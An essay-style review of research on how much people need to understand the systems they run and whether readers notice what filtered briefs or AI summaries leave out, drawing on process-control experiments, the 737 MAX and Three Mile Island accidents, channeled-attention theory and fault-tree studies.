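The strongest evidence against teaching people how things work comes from simulated factories. In *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, Morris and Rouse (1985) had people run PLANT, a computer simulation of a production process. Everyone received minimal instructions. One group received nothing else, a second also received operating procedures, a third received principles describing how the parts of the process affect one another over time, and a fourth received both. Every group had to keep production going while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures.

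A written test showed that the groups had learned different things, but this made no difference to how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The groups with procedures ran the plant more steadily. Morris's dissertation, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), appears to report the same experiment. She concluded that training should include theory only judiciously and that more effort should go into writing good procedures. She also recommended helping operators use the knowledge they already have.

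This result contradicts the idea that people who know how a system works cope better with the unexpected, and it fits with earlier work. *On Looking into the Black Box*, a 1985 review by the same two researchers, Rouse and Morris, lists five studies of process control, including their own, in which teaching theories or principles did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. In electronics, Foley reviewed seven studies of people who repair equipment and concluded that their scores on theory tests did not correlate with how well they did the job. In one of the seven, Williams and Whitmore found that technicians knew the most theory and were worst at finding faults just after training, and that three years later they knew the least theory and were best at finding faults.

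Kieras's distinction between connections and principles partly explains this. Many of the training courses taught thermodynamics or circuit theory, and an operator can't easily work out from these which valve to turn. But the distinction doesn't fully explain the PLANT result, because the principles taught there described the process that people were controlling. One possible reason is that the phaser panel stays the same while a person traces a path through it, whereas the plant keeps changing and leaves less time to think. Another is that people don't always realise that something they learned applies. Rouse and Morris cite several studies in which people used a clue, an analogy or a general principle only if someone had told them when to use it.

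Understanding can also change the kinds of mistakes people make without changing how many they make. In *Analysis of User Procedural Compliance in Controlling a Simulated Process*, Mann and Hammer (1986) gave one group procedures for a simulated plant and another group the same kind of procedures plus the theory. The two groups made different types of procedural error. This can happen when people give up too early because they think they know the answer, as some of Kieras and Bovair's learners did.

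Procedures are still not a solution for events that nobody foresaw. Rouse and Morris point out that it is probably impossible to write procedures and check that they will succeed if a system is very complex or completely unanticipated situations can arise. Trainers can then only hope that people will draw on what they know. Rouse and Morris suggest practice on several different systems, which in some experiments helped people solve problems on a new one.

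In nearly all these experiments, people knew there was a failure to deal with. One exception in Rouse and Morris's review is a study by Kessel and Wickens, which tested whether people notice a failure at all. People who had first practised controlling a system by hand were later better at detecting failures while monitoring an automatic controller than people who had only practised monitoring. Kessel and Wickens inferred that hands-on practice had taught the first group which signs to watch. Other studies of the same question gave mixed results. If the finding holds more widely, people may learn when to be suspicious from doing the work, not from a brief or a lecture.

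### Displays for unanticipated events

If operators don't use what they learned in the classroom, designers could put the knowledge on the screen instead. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed this around 1990 under the name *ecological interface design*. They reasoned that practice prepares operators for familiar events, and written procedures can prepare them for rare events that a designer has anticipated, but neither exists for an event that nobody anticipated. But the laws of physics still hold during such an event, and a fault often shows up as a mismatch between measurements. If 10 litres a second flow into a tank, 6 flow out and the level stays the same, either the tank is leaking or a gauge is wrong, even if the designer never thought of leaks. An ecological display draws such balances so that operators can see a mismatch without calculating it.

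Vicente and his colleagues tested the idea on DURESS, a simulated plant in which pumps and valves feed two heated reservoirs. Operators had to supply enough water at the right temperature. One display showed the state of the components and the targets to meet. The other, the ecological display, also showed how water and energy moved through the plant and whether the amounts balanced. In the longest experiment, six people, three per display, ran the plant regularly for about six months. During normal operation the two groups were about equally fast on average, although people with the plainer display sometimes took twice as long as usual even after months of practice. People with the ecological display had a clearer advantage when the experimenters introduced faults, including in working out what had gone wrong.

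Operators who thought about what an ecological display showed them seemed to gain a good understanding of the plant, but someone who merely reacted to the picture could perform adequately and learn little. With three people per display, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the display rather than the people. The plainer display also gave operators far more information than a decision-sufficient brief would, since it let them see every component, and it never told them what to do. Still, the comparison suggests that information with no bearing on a normal day's decisions can help when something breaks.

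### The 737 MAX

Boeing's reasoning about its 737 MAX airliner resembled the case for decision-sufficient explanation. The company had added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing did not describe MCAS in its pilot manuals. It assumed that if the software misfired, pilots would not need to know why the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) was moving. They would see it moving when it shouldn't and flip two switches to cut power to its motor, a procedure they already knew.

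In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia. The crew did not flip the switches, and all 189 people on board died. The pilots were dealing with several warnings at once, and the stabiliser kept stopping and starting instead of running continuously, so the problem did not look like the one in the procedure.

In this case we can fairly easily separate what was withheld from what was misunderstood. The pilots did not know the software existed. They also misread what the aircraft was doing, and the people at Boeing who decided what pilots needed to know had a wrong model of how a crew would respond.

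There is evidence that the missing information was not decisive. A day earlier, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had not heard of MCAS either, but they flipped the switches and landed safely. They left the switches out of their written report, so the next crew never learned what had worked. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the gap in the manuals, the reliance on a single sensor, a wrongly calibrated replacement part and poor maintenance records.

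The second crash is harder to blame on secrecy. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded airlines of the procedure, and Boeing told them about MCAS. In March 2019 the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. American investigators later said that the Ethiopian report had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to control the speed. Others blame the design, because they think the crew should not have had to counteract the aircraft's own software. Either way, telling the pilots what to do was not enough, and a fuller explanation might not have been either.

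### Three Mile Island

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had more time. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because the signal holding the valve open had stopped, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor's core melted.

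The operators made matters worse by following their training. They had learned to prevent the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure, from filling up with water. When the water level in it rose, they concluded that there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply. That would normally have been a reasonable inference, but with the valve stuck open, water was boiling in the reactor and the level in the pressuriser no longer showed how much was left.

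The operators lacked some of the information they needed. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning did not reach them. The operators also had no instrument that directly showed the water level in the reactor. Other signs were available, but they explained them away. For example, the pipe behind the valve was hot, but this did not seem strange because the valve had been leaking for some time. A supervisor arriving for the next shift eventually suspected the valve and had a backup valve closed.

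The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious one. But it put much of the responsibility on the training, the procedures, the control room and the organisations behind them. Regulators later required an adviser with engineering training on each shift. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents of this kind are inevitable in systems that have little slack and whose parts interact in complex ways. If he is right, better-informed operators would prevent some accidents, but not all.

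### From control rooms to AI briefings

Unlike a training manual, an AI system can add detail when a person asks for it, which weakens the case for teaching everyone the mechanism in advance. The connections that helped Kieras's learners fitted on a few pages, and an AI system could supply them during a malfunction to someone who had never needed them before. It could also show people which part of their knowledge applies, which Rouse and Morris found much training failed to do. If the AI system recognises the failure, a person who usually relies on briefs might do as well as one who took the course.

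But the person has to ask, and in most of the experiments the researchers had already told people that something might be broken. The Lion Air crew had only minutes and many alarms to deal with, which would have made a conversation difficult. The operators at Three Mile Island had two hours, but they thought they knew what was happening, so they might not have asked about the valve.

The experiments also used closed systems, with a fixed set of parts that the experimenter understood completely. Their results probably apply best to AI advice about machinery such as the dam. We can learn much less from them about a minister reading a brief on a new drug or law, where nobody understands the whole system and the consequences of a wrong move may take years to appear. Even with machinery, more detail helps only if it comes from a source other than the mistaken one. At Three Mile Island, an assistant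 that relied on the same signal as the light would have wrongly reported that the valve was closed, and asking it for more detail would not have corrected the error.

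## Would someone who sees only relevant information notice that the model is wrong?

The operators at Three Mile Island had about two hours to find their mistake, whereas a dam manager who works from briefs has years. If the briefs rest on a false model of the dam, one might expect the results to reveal the error eventually, even if nobody looks for it. Discovering that one's assumptions are wrong from information gathered for another purpose is called *incidental learning*. It matters here because someone who trusts the model has no reason to test it.

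In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, the economists Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) work out when incidental learning happens. The paper has not yet appeared in a journal, and Gagnon-Bartsch's *Publications* lists it as "revise and resubmit" at the Quarterly Journal of Economics. The paper concerns people who decide for themselves what to ignore, so it applies only indirectly to a reader whose information an AI system has already filtered.

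### Attention guided by a mistaken model

The theory describes a person who faces a similar decision again and again. Each time, she receives some information, acts, and can see both what happened and what would have happened if she had acted differently, so a lack of data never prevents her from learning. She updates her beliefs correctly and chooses what looks best to her. Her only mistake is that the truth is not among the possibilities she considers.

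She also ignores whatever her model implies is useless. A *sufficient attentional strategy* is a way of ignoring things that, by her own reckoning, costs her nothing. Let h be everything she could know so far, n(h) the part she notices, and π her model of the world. If x is her act, y is what happens and u is her payoff, then in the simplest case the strategy is sufficient if, at every point she thinks she could reach,

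max over x of E_π[ u(x, y) | n(h) ] = max over x of E_π[ u(x, y) | h ].

This is almost the definition of a decision-sufficient explanation, except that what she notices replaces the brief. But the subscript π means that she calculates both sides from her own model, which is false, so she can satisfy the equation and still lose a lot. A sufficient strategy is *minimal* if she would expect to do worse by ignoring anything more.

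An error is *attentionally stable* if she can follow some sufficient strategy and never discover the error from what she notices. In Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' theory, she abandons her model if the data she notices become infinitely less probable under it than under the true model. Low probability under her model isn't enough by itself. Any exact sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is extremely unlikely, but only something like 1,000 heads in a row points to a better explanation than a fair coin. The theory deals only with errors that a person who paid attention to everything would eventually discover.

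### A cold medicine that does nothing

Their main example is a patient who keeps buying a useless cold medicine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all colds clear up quickly, with or without the drug. A quick recovery is worth 10 to the patient, and the drug costs 2. The patient isn't sure how well the drug works, so they keep careful track of the colds they treat with it. But they are certain that only 20% of untreated colds clear up quickly.

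| | What the patient comes to believe | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of quick recovery with the drug | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of quick recovery without it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Effect of the drug | 0.3 | 0 |
| Expected payoff per cold with the drug | 3 | 3 |
| Expected payoff per cold without it | 2 | 5 |

The drug is worth buying if it raises the chance of a quick recovery by more than 2/10, or 0.2. The patient sees an effect of 0.3, so they buy it for every cold and expect to gain 1 each time. In fact the drug has no effect, and the patient loses 2 per cold.

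The patient's records are accurate, and half of the treated colds do clear up quickly. The patient's model predicts this, so the records fit the model as well as they fit the truth. Another thousand treated colds would only make the patient more confident that the drug works half the time.

The patient's model is wrong about untreated colds, and the patient may see plenty of those too, for example in a colleague who never takes the drug. If five of the colleague's next ten colds clear up quickly, that result is about nine times as likely under the truth as under the patient's model. If 50 of the next 100 do, it is about five billion times as likely. But the patient sees no reason to count these recoveries, and may well notice each time that the colleague is already back at work without ever adding them up.

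### Which errors come to light

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that someone following a minimal strategy never registers an event that she considers impossible. She doesn't distinguish that event from others because, in her model, doing so could never improve a decision. For example, someone who believes that all doctors agree will ask one doctor and never learn that the others would have disagreed.

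Taken literally, this claim is too strong, and the paper acknowledges that people who had never heard of nuclear weapons would still notice a mushroom cloud. But people miss surprisingly large things when they are looking for something else. In one experiment the paper cites, many experienced radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, even though eye-tracking showed that some had looked straight at it. And the theory is mostly about patterns spread over many individually unremarkable events, which are easier to miss.

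People are also more likely to keep an error if they never ask a question than if they ask it with only wrong answers in mind. Suppose the patient is unsure whether the chance of a quick recovery without the drug is 0.2 or 0.4. At 0.2 the drug is worth buying, but at 0.4 it isn't, because it would add only 0.1. The patient now has a reason to count how many untreated colds end quickly. The share will settle near a half, and the patient will learn that both numbers were wrong.

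For similar reasons, a false cure for baldness is easier to detect than a false cure for colds. Its users keep checking whether their hair has grown, while colds always go away, with or without treatment. The theory also suggests that people will keep using overly coarse categories longer than overly fine ones. Someone who draws a pointless distinction may eventually notice that it makes no difference, but nothing prompts someone who has overlooked a distinction to start drawing it.

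People may not discover even the mistakes that cause them large losses, because whether someone looks at a piece of information depends on what she thinks it is worth, not on its real value. If the drug's price and the value of recovery were both a thousand times higher, the patient would lose 2,000 per cold and still see no reason to count the untreated colds.

Whether someone discovers the mistake depends more on what else they have to keep track of. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues imagine a bagel seller who must report total profits for tax. If she is wrong about how many bagels people buy at her usual price, she will find out because her profits won't match her expectations. But her profits won't reveal a mistake about how many they would buy at a higher price, even if that mistake costs her more. The economist Steven Levitt studied a real bagel seller who got quantities roughly right but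 persistently set poor prices, which Levitt blamed on limited feedback. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues reply that Levitt found the mistake in the same data the seller had, which suggests that the seller had enough data.

The dam manager could be lucky in the same way if the job included checking the water balance shown on an ecological display. A manager who receives only "heavy rain, open" has no water balance to check.

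### How certain must the person be?

The theory depends on the person giving the truth a probability of exactly zero. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that this assumption seems fragile, since with even the slightest doubt she would eventually find her mistake. But they also make another extreme assumption, that she attends fully to anything that might ever prove useful. They intend the two assumptions together to roughly approximate a real person, who has some doubts but for whom attention takes effort.

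The cold medicine example suggests that this is reasonable. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 1% chance that untreated colds clear up as often as treated ones. If they do, giving up the drug would save 2 per cold. Over the next 100 colds, the patient can expect to gain at most 0.01 × 2 × 100 = 2 from finding out, which is the price of one dose. Most people would not spend years recording a colleague's colds to gain that much. So a small doubt may make little practical difference, although a larger one would.

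People may also see the evidence against their model and keep it anyway. Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* shows that when people compare their model with its competitors, a wrong model can survive an infinite amount of data, even if one of the competitors is correct. A simple wrong model that people hold firmly can outlast a complicated correct one.

### Seaweed farmers and their own data

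If people overlook what they already have, giving them more data may not help. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues show that if a person's error can persist without a full archive of past events, it can persist even when she has access to one, because she looks up only what she thinks she needs. For example, a forgetful patient who keeps a diary of when he takes his pills won't learn how forgetful he is unless he has a reason to read it.

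An archive can even make the error harder to notice. In another of their examples, a manager underestimates how good an employee is, and gives the employee important work only if the employee succeeds more than half the time. A manager who has to rely on memory must keep a running tally, which will be higher than the manager thought possible. With a searchable archive, the manager can check each morning whether the employee is above or below half, and never see the tally.

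The best field evidence comes from Nusa Penida in Indonesia, where farmers grow seaweed by tying cuttings, called pods, to lines in shallow water. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had grown seaweed for 18 years on average, with many harvests a year. Almost all had an opinion about the best distance between pods, but about 85% did not know how big their own pods were and would not guess what size was best.

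The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, they sorted the farmer's usual pods into small, medium and large and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted pods of set weights and also compared gaps of 15 and 20 centimetres. The farmers' usual spacing, which they had paid attention to, was close to the best, but their usual pod size, which they had not paid attention to, was far from it.

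The farmers had watched or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they had all the results, but they had barely changed their pod sizes when the researchers came back. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of the returns from his own plot, showing which size had done best, and talked it through with him. A further survey about two months later found that farmers had changed their methods.

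Hanna and colleagues assume that a farmer, unlike the patient, gives pod size some chance of mattering, but too small a chance to justify the effort of tracking it. They show that the resulting losses can be far larger than the effort saved. So people can persist in an expensive error even when they aren't certain that the information they ignore is irrelevant.

The study also supports short briefs, because a table of a few lines led farmers to change their methods when 18 years of raw experience had not. But the table covered something the farmers had not asked about, and it worked because the researchers already suspected that pod size mattered. A brief written to answer the farmers' own questions would have covered spacing, which they already had about right. The enumerators also told the farmers which size was best, so the farmers may have followed the advice without understanding why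 it was good.

### Why fresh eyes help

Outsiders can catch mistakes that insiders miss, even when the outsiders know less and start with the same mistake. In another version of the bagel example, the seller correctly believes that the market is weak but wrongly thinks that a low price is best in a weak market. A consultant shares the seller's beliefs about how many bagels people buy at each price, but doesn't know whether the market is weak or strong. To find out, the consultant tracks sales at both prices. The figures don't match what either of them expected from a weak market or a strong one, so the consultant realises that something is wrong. The seller doesn't track sales because they already know that the market is weak, and so doesn't discover the mistake.

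The consultant's advantage comes from having to work something out. If the seller says on the first day that the market is weak, the consultant has no reason to track sales either, and the mistake again goes unnoticed. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove more generally that telling people a truth they would have worked out themselves can prevent them from discovering an error. This is worrying for anyone who relies on briefs, because briefs are meant to supply such answers.

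Some true information has the opposite effect. Suppose the seller explains away odd sales figures by assuming that demand keeps changing. Telling the seller that demand is steady rules out that explanation. So a brief can make it easier or harder to notice that a model is wrong, depending on which facts it contains.

*Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) tested a question close to this one with 128 students. In each of 200 rounds, a computer picked one of 100 projects, of which 15 were successes, and ran a test on it that was right 80% of the time. The students estimated the chance that the project was a success if the test was positive, and then saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded. On average, 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures test positive, so the correct answer is 12/29, or 41%. Many people say 80% because they ignore how rare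 successes are, a mistake psychologists call *base-rate neglect*.

Half the students learned at the start how many projects were successes and how reliable the test was. The other half had to rely on the results alone. Other groups did the same task with extra help.

| What the students received | Average final estimate after a positive test |
|---|---|
| Both numbers | 54% |
| Neither number | 46% |
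| Both numbers, and a message if their first answer was wrong | 43% |
| Both numbers, and a running summary of the results | 44% |
| Neither number, but a running summary of the results | 41% |

The students who received the two numbers ended up further from the truth than those who received neither. The numbers were accurate, and they were enough for anyone who knew how to combine them. But in the first round, 56% of the students who received them gave the answers that base-rate neglect predicts, and these students account for the difference between the groups. The rest ended up doing about as well as the students who had received neither number.

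In another version, students could stop looking at results whenever they liked and keep their current answers for all remaining rounds. Only half of those who had the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those without them. The theory of channeled attention would predict this, because people who think they know the answer stop looking. But Esponda and colleagues estimate that this explains only about half of the effect, and that the other half comes from students giving too little weight to results they did see.

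The error was also easier to correct than the patient's. Students who had the numbers began with an average estimate of 64%, so they moved ten points in the right direction, and only 13% gave the base-rate-neglect answers in both the first round and the last. A single message that their first answer was wrong brought them almost to the correct answer. But nobody can send the dam manager such a message without already knowing that the manager is wrong.

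At the end of the experiment, all the students were given a new problem and told its numbers, which were different. This time, the students who had been given the numbers from the start did better on average. Those who had learned from results alone had found roughly the right answer without learning how to calculate it. Even when feedback teaches people that they have reasoned badly, they may not apply the lesson reliably to new problems. *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023) reports a related experiment in which only half of the students who had learned a principle from feedback kept to it when the numbers changed.

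Difficulty can have a similar effect to ignorance. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe a new employee who treats her coworkers' opinions as independent, although the coworkers talk to one another. If she always finds out later whether advice was good, she can judge each coworker separately and never notice her mistake, but if she rarely finds out, she has to compare the coworkers with each other and then sees that they are repeating the same thing. Esponda and colleagues found some support for this effect of difficulty in a voting task. When they made the task description more complicated, students were less confident in their first answers, and those who had the key numbers learned as well as those who didn't.

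### Handing the decision to an AI system

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also let the person hand each decision to someone else, or to an algorithm, that does whatever is best according to her own model. They prove that there is then always a sufficient strategy under which her error persists, in which she needs to notice only that she is delegating.

Their example is a ride-hailing company whose customers react much more strongly to a rise from $14.99 to $15.00 than to other one-cent rises. The company doesn't know this, and its pricing algorithm assumes demand changes smoothly. Managers who accept the recommended prices never look at the figures that would reveal the stronger reaction. If they had to study demand closely to set prices themselves, they might see it.

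This result shows only that people who delegate can stay wrong, not how often they do. A manager might still look through the sales figures out of curiosity, or because an investor asked about them. The proof also assumes that the delegate shares the user's mistake, but an AI system may well have a better model than its user.

Suppose an AI system has the information that half of untreated colds clear up quickly, and it advises the patient not to take the drug. A patient who delegates the decision and follows the advice saves 2 per cold. The advice conflicts with the patient's belief that the drug works, so the patient might ask why or ignore the advice. But a patient who simply complies could keep that belief and might recommend the drug to a friend who never consults the system.

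An AI system could also be wrong in a different way from its user. Suppose it correctly puts the chance of recovery without the drug at 0.5 but wrongly puts the chance with the drug at 0.8. It recommends the drug because the improvement, 0.3, is more than 0.2. The patient, who thinks the chances are 0.2 without the drug and 0.5 with it, agrees. They have reached the same conclusion through different mistakes, and the patient is likely to take the agreement as confirmation.

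The patient's own records show that only half of the treated colds clear up quickly, so the patient could catch the system's error by comparing those records with a forecast such as "Take the drug, and about eight colds in ten should clear up quickly." The advice "take the drug" doesn't contradict the records by itself. But a patient who was going to follow the advice anyway doesn't need the forecast to decide, so a brief limited to what the decision requires would leave it out. Even with the forecast, the patient would have to keep counting recoveries, and someone who has handed over the decision has less reason to do that.

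An AI system could also do the counting. The patient ignores untreated colds because tracking them takes effort, but a system that already holds the records can check them with almost no effort, much as Levitt checked the bagel seller's. Whether the patient learns the result depends on how the system selects relevant information. If the selection is based on the patient's beliefs, the system will leave out the recovery rate for untreated colds, because the patient is already certain of it.

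## Can a reader tell when the filter has left something out?

A patient who isn't shown the recovery rate for untreated colds can't tell that it is missing. The dam manager has the same problem. Suppose the brief is "heavy rain, open" on two different days. On the first day, the wall is sound and the relevance filter had no finding of damage to pass on. On the second, an inspector has found a crack, but the filter has dropped the finding by mistake. The two briefs are identical, so the manager can't tell from reading them, however carefully, which day the wall is cracked.

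The manager can tell the days apart only by using information from outside the brief. Checking everything the filter omitted would mean reading the full report again. The only alternative is to know enough to infer that something should be there. An engineer who knows that inspections take place every April, and that inspectors of old dams nearly always find some defect, will wonder why the briefs in May never mention the wall.

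Even a manager who thinks of cracks needs to know how reliable the filter is, because a brief that mentions no crack reads the same however many cracks the filter drops. Suppose again that the chance of a crack is 0.1, and that the filter never reports a crack that isn't there. If the filter passes on nine cracks out of ten, the chance of a crack falls to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%, when the brief mentions none. If it passes on only half of all cracks, the chance falls to about 5%. If it drops every crack, the chance is still 10%.

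### The car that wouldn't start

Psychologists have measured how well people allow for gaps in what they read. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a kind of diagram that engineers draw to judge how a system might fail. Each branch stands for one type of failure. The main figures are in their later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

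Their diagram showed why a car might fail to start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, and a seventh covered "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would account for. Some saw a version with three branches missing. If they had allowed for the gap, they would have raised "all other problems" by the total that students with the full diagram gave those three branches.

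| Who saw which diagram | Number of people | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full diagram | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full diagram | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

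One group of students made about 16% of the necessary adjustment and the other about 28%. They attributed most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. For example, when the starting system, ignition and mischief were cut from the diagram, the share of failures attributed to the battery rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a cut diagram thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A brief with gaps may therefore hide a particular danger and also make a dam look safer overall.

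The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as laypeople, which seems a little harsh. On the same cut diagram, the mechanics made about 41% of the adjustment, while the students made 16%. The groups of mechanics were too small for the exact figure to mean much, but the difference suggests that expertise helps. Still, the mechanics gave the missing problems only about half the weight they should have.

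The last column of the table treats the answers to the full diagram as correct, but they may not be. Seeing "mischief" on a diagram could lead people to blame it for more failures than it causes. Even then, people's estimates would depend heavily on what somebody else had chosen to list.

The experiment also made the gaps fairly easy to notice. The students read in the instructions that the branches probably did not cover every possibility, and the diagram had a line for any others. They also presumably knew that cars have an ignition. A typical brief has no line for other things that could go wrong, and the manager may know much less about dams than the students did about cars.

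### Why people allow too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, consider three explanations. Causes missing from the page may not come to mind. The branches may be ambiguous, so someone might count a bad starter motor as a battery problem. People may also trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important.

That trust is often reasonable, because most of what a usually reliable filter omits is unimportant. But the trust should grow as the filter improves. A manager who has read a thousand good briefs has better grounds for accepting the next one than a manager who has read ten, and is probably less likely to look for the rare omission that matters. A list of headings might help someone who has forgotten about the wall, but it would help less if the reader remembers the wall and assumes that the filter would have mentioned any trouble.

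*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a cut fault tree than people who knew less, but still did not fully allow for what was missing. So an engineer would probably do better than a newcomer with the same brief, but might still be too quick to assume the brief is complete.

People seem to make a similar mistake with ordinary written information. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) argue in *The illusion of information adequacy* that people rarely consider what they may be missing, and so assume they have enough information to understand a situation. They gave some of their 1,261 participants all the information about an invented situation and gave others about half of it.

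Ideally, people with less information would be less confident and would ask for more. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, which draws on research into how consumers respond to incomplete product information, notes that a cue about the missing information can help. But an advertiser has little reason to provide that cue, and a filter that has wrongly classed a crack as routine maintenance has no record of anything important to warn about.

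### What AI summaries drop

An AI filter can leave out a fact even if the underlying model would recognise its importance. In a small exploratory test from 2026, which was not peer-reviewed, a researcher wrote six generally positive status reports and put one urgent fact in each. For example, one report announced a successful move to a new database but mentioned in a single line that the nightly backups still pointed to the old one, so nobody was backing up current data. An AI model summarised each report, and a model then checked each summary for anything that needed urgent attention.

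When the instruction was simply to summarise, the answer identified the danger 38% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 62% of the time with the larger GPT-4o. Yet a model that saw only the crucial line called it urgent. Even fairly long summaries kept trivial details and dropped the danger, so lack of space was not the problem. When the researcher asked for a summary that noted anything needing attention, the answer identified the danger every time with both models.

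Summarising a summary made it more likely that the danger would be left out. With GPT-4o-mini, the danger still appeared 80% of the time after one round and 25% after four. With a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it appeared every time after one round and 67% of the time after four. If a regional office and then a ministry each use an AI system to shorten an inspector's report, the minister may be in a similar position to the reader of the fourth summary.

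Claude Haiku 4.5 also made a different kind of mistake with the backup report. Its summary mentioned the problem but described it as not immediately critical while the old database kept running. That was false, because the new data had no backup either way. A reader who checked only whether the summary mentioned backups would have missed the mistake.

The test used so few reports that the percentages are rough at best. The repeated summaries covered only three reports per model, one person did all the scoring, and much more capable models are now available. The effect of the instruction was large enough to justify a follow-up, but the researcher chose facts that the models already identified as urgent. Asking for "anything that needs attention" would not keep a fact in the summary if the filter wrongly treats it as harmless. And since an AI model read the summaries, the test doesn't show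 what a person would have noticed.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Readers may also fill a gap without noticing it. In the credit-score interviews by Xuan and colleagues, for example, participants answered the same four questions about each of three kinds of explanation, although no single explanation contained enough information to answer all four.

One explanation used curves to show how the score would change if one factor, such as the rate of on-time payments, went up or down. All nine participants tried to work out from the curves how much each factor contributed to the current score, which the curves do not show. One reasoned that the steepest curve must belong to the factor that mattered most. All nine also assumed the curves would look the same for other applicants. A second explanation showed the smallest set of changes that would produce a better score, and seven participants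 took the factors in that set to be the most important.

The participants then saw all three explanations on one screen. Together, these answered all four questions, but many participants still relied on the explanation they liked best. One participant had wrongly read the importance of each factor from the curves, and took another explanation as confirmation because it seemed to match. So a second document may strengthen a mistaken reading of the first.

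The chatbot that did help people in the larger online test first checked whether the current explanation could answer the person's question. If it couldn't, the chatbot explained why and then offered one that could. Xuan and colleagues based this design on research showing that people often keep a misconception after learning the correct facts, unless someone also points out what is wrong with it.

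The dam manager's misconception might be that the brief would have mentioned any problem with the wall. Telling the manager about this year's crack corrects one fact but may leave that assumption in place for next year. A chatbot could challenge the assumption if the manager asked about the wall. But the designers of the credit chatbot knew in advance what each type of explanation could support, and nobody has a comparable list of the findings that a filter has dropped by mistake.

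### Checking one filter with another

A second filter could check whatever the first one dropped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each filter misses one important item in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of important items, down from 10% with one filter. If the second filter misses six in ten of the items the first one missed, the figure is 6%. If it misses all of them, the figure stays at 10%, and the second filter catches nothing more, though it may make the reader more confident.

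Adding a third filter raises the same question of whether its errors are independent. To find out, someone has to compare the filters' choices with a list of important items that none of them produced. Making that list takes knowledge of the domain, so more filters can reduce the need for an informed person but can't remove it.

Engineers have sometimes been wrong about whether backup systems would fail independently, even when they could inspect the whole system. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems for its reactor, so that others could take over if one failed. But the cables that controlled them ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Slovic and colleagues list this kind of mistake among the ways experts become overconfident about safety.

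Two filters can also omit the same things without being physically connected. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which Combs and Slovic compared how two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, covered 41 causes of death. Diabetes killed about twice as many Americans as homicide did. In the months studied, the Oregon paper reported 278 deaths from homicide and none from diabetes, while the Massachusetts paper reported 208 from homicide and one from diabetes. Across all the causes, the numbers of deaths the two papers reported correlated at 0.97, so reading both would have done little to reveal what each left out.

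People's estimates of deaths from each cause followed the coverage closely, even after the researchers adjusted for the true figures. As Slovic and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the papers misled their readers, because papers may also print what readers already care about. But an AI filter that learns what its users find relevant could have the same problem. Two AI systems that learned from similar text and similar users might resemble the two newspapers. A simple rule that passes on every inspection finding would probably make different mistakes from either AI system.

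### Auditing a random sample

A person can also check a filter directly by reading some of what it omitted. Let p be the share of omitted items that matter, r the chance that the auditor recognises such an item on reading it, and n the number of items the auditor reads. Each item drawn at random then has a chance of pr of being an important item that the auditor recognises. The chance of finding at least one is

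1 − (1 − pr)^n.

Suppose that 1% of the omitted items matter.

| Share of important items the auditor recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 100 items | Items to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 63% | 299 |
| One in five | 18% | 1,497 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

Every auditor gets the same 100 items, so the differences between their audits come entirely from what each auditor knows. An audit therefore depends on the broad understanding that the filter seemed to make unnecessary.

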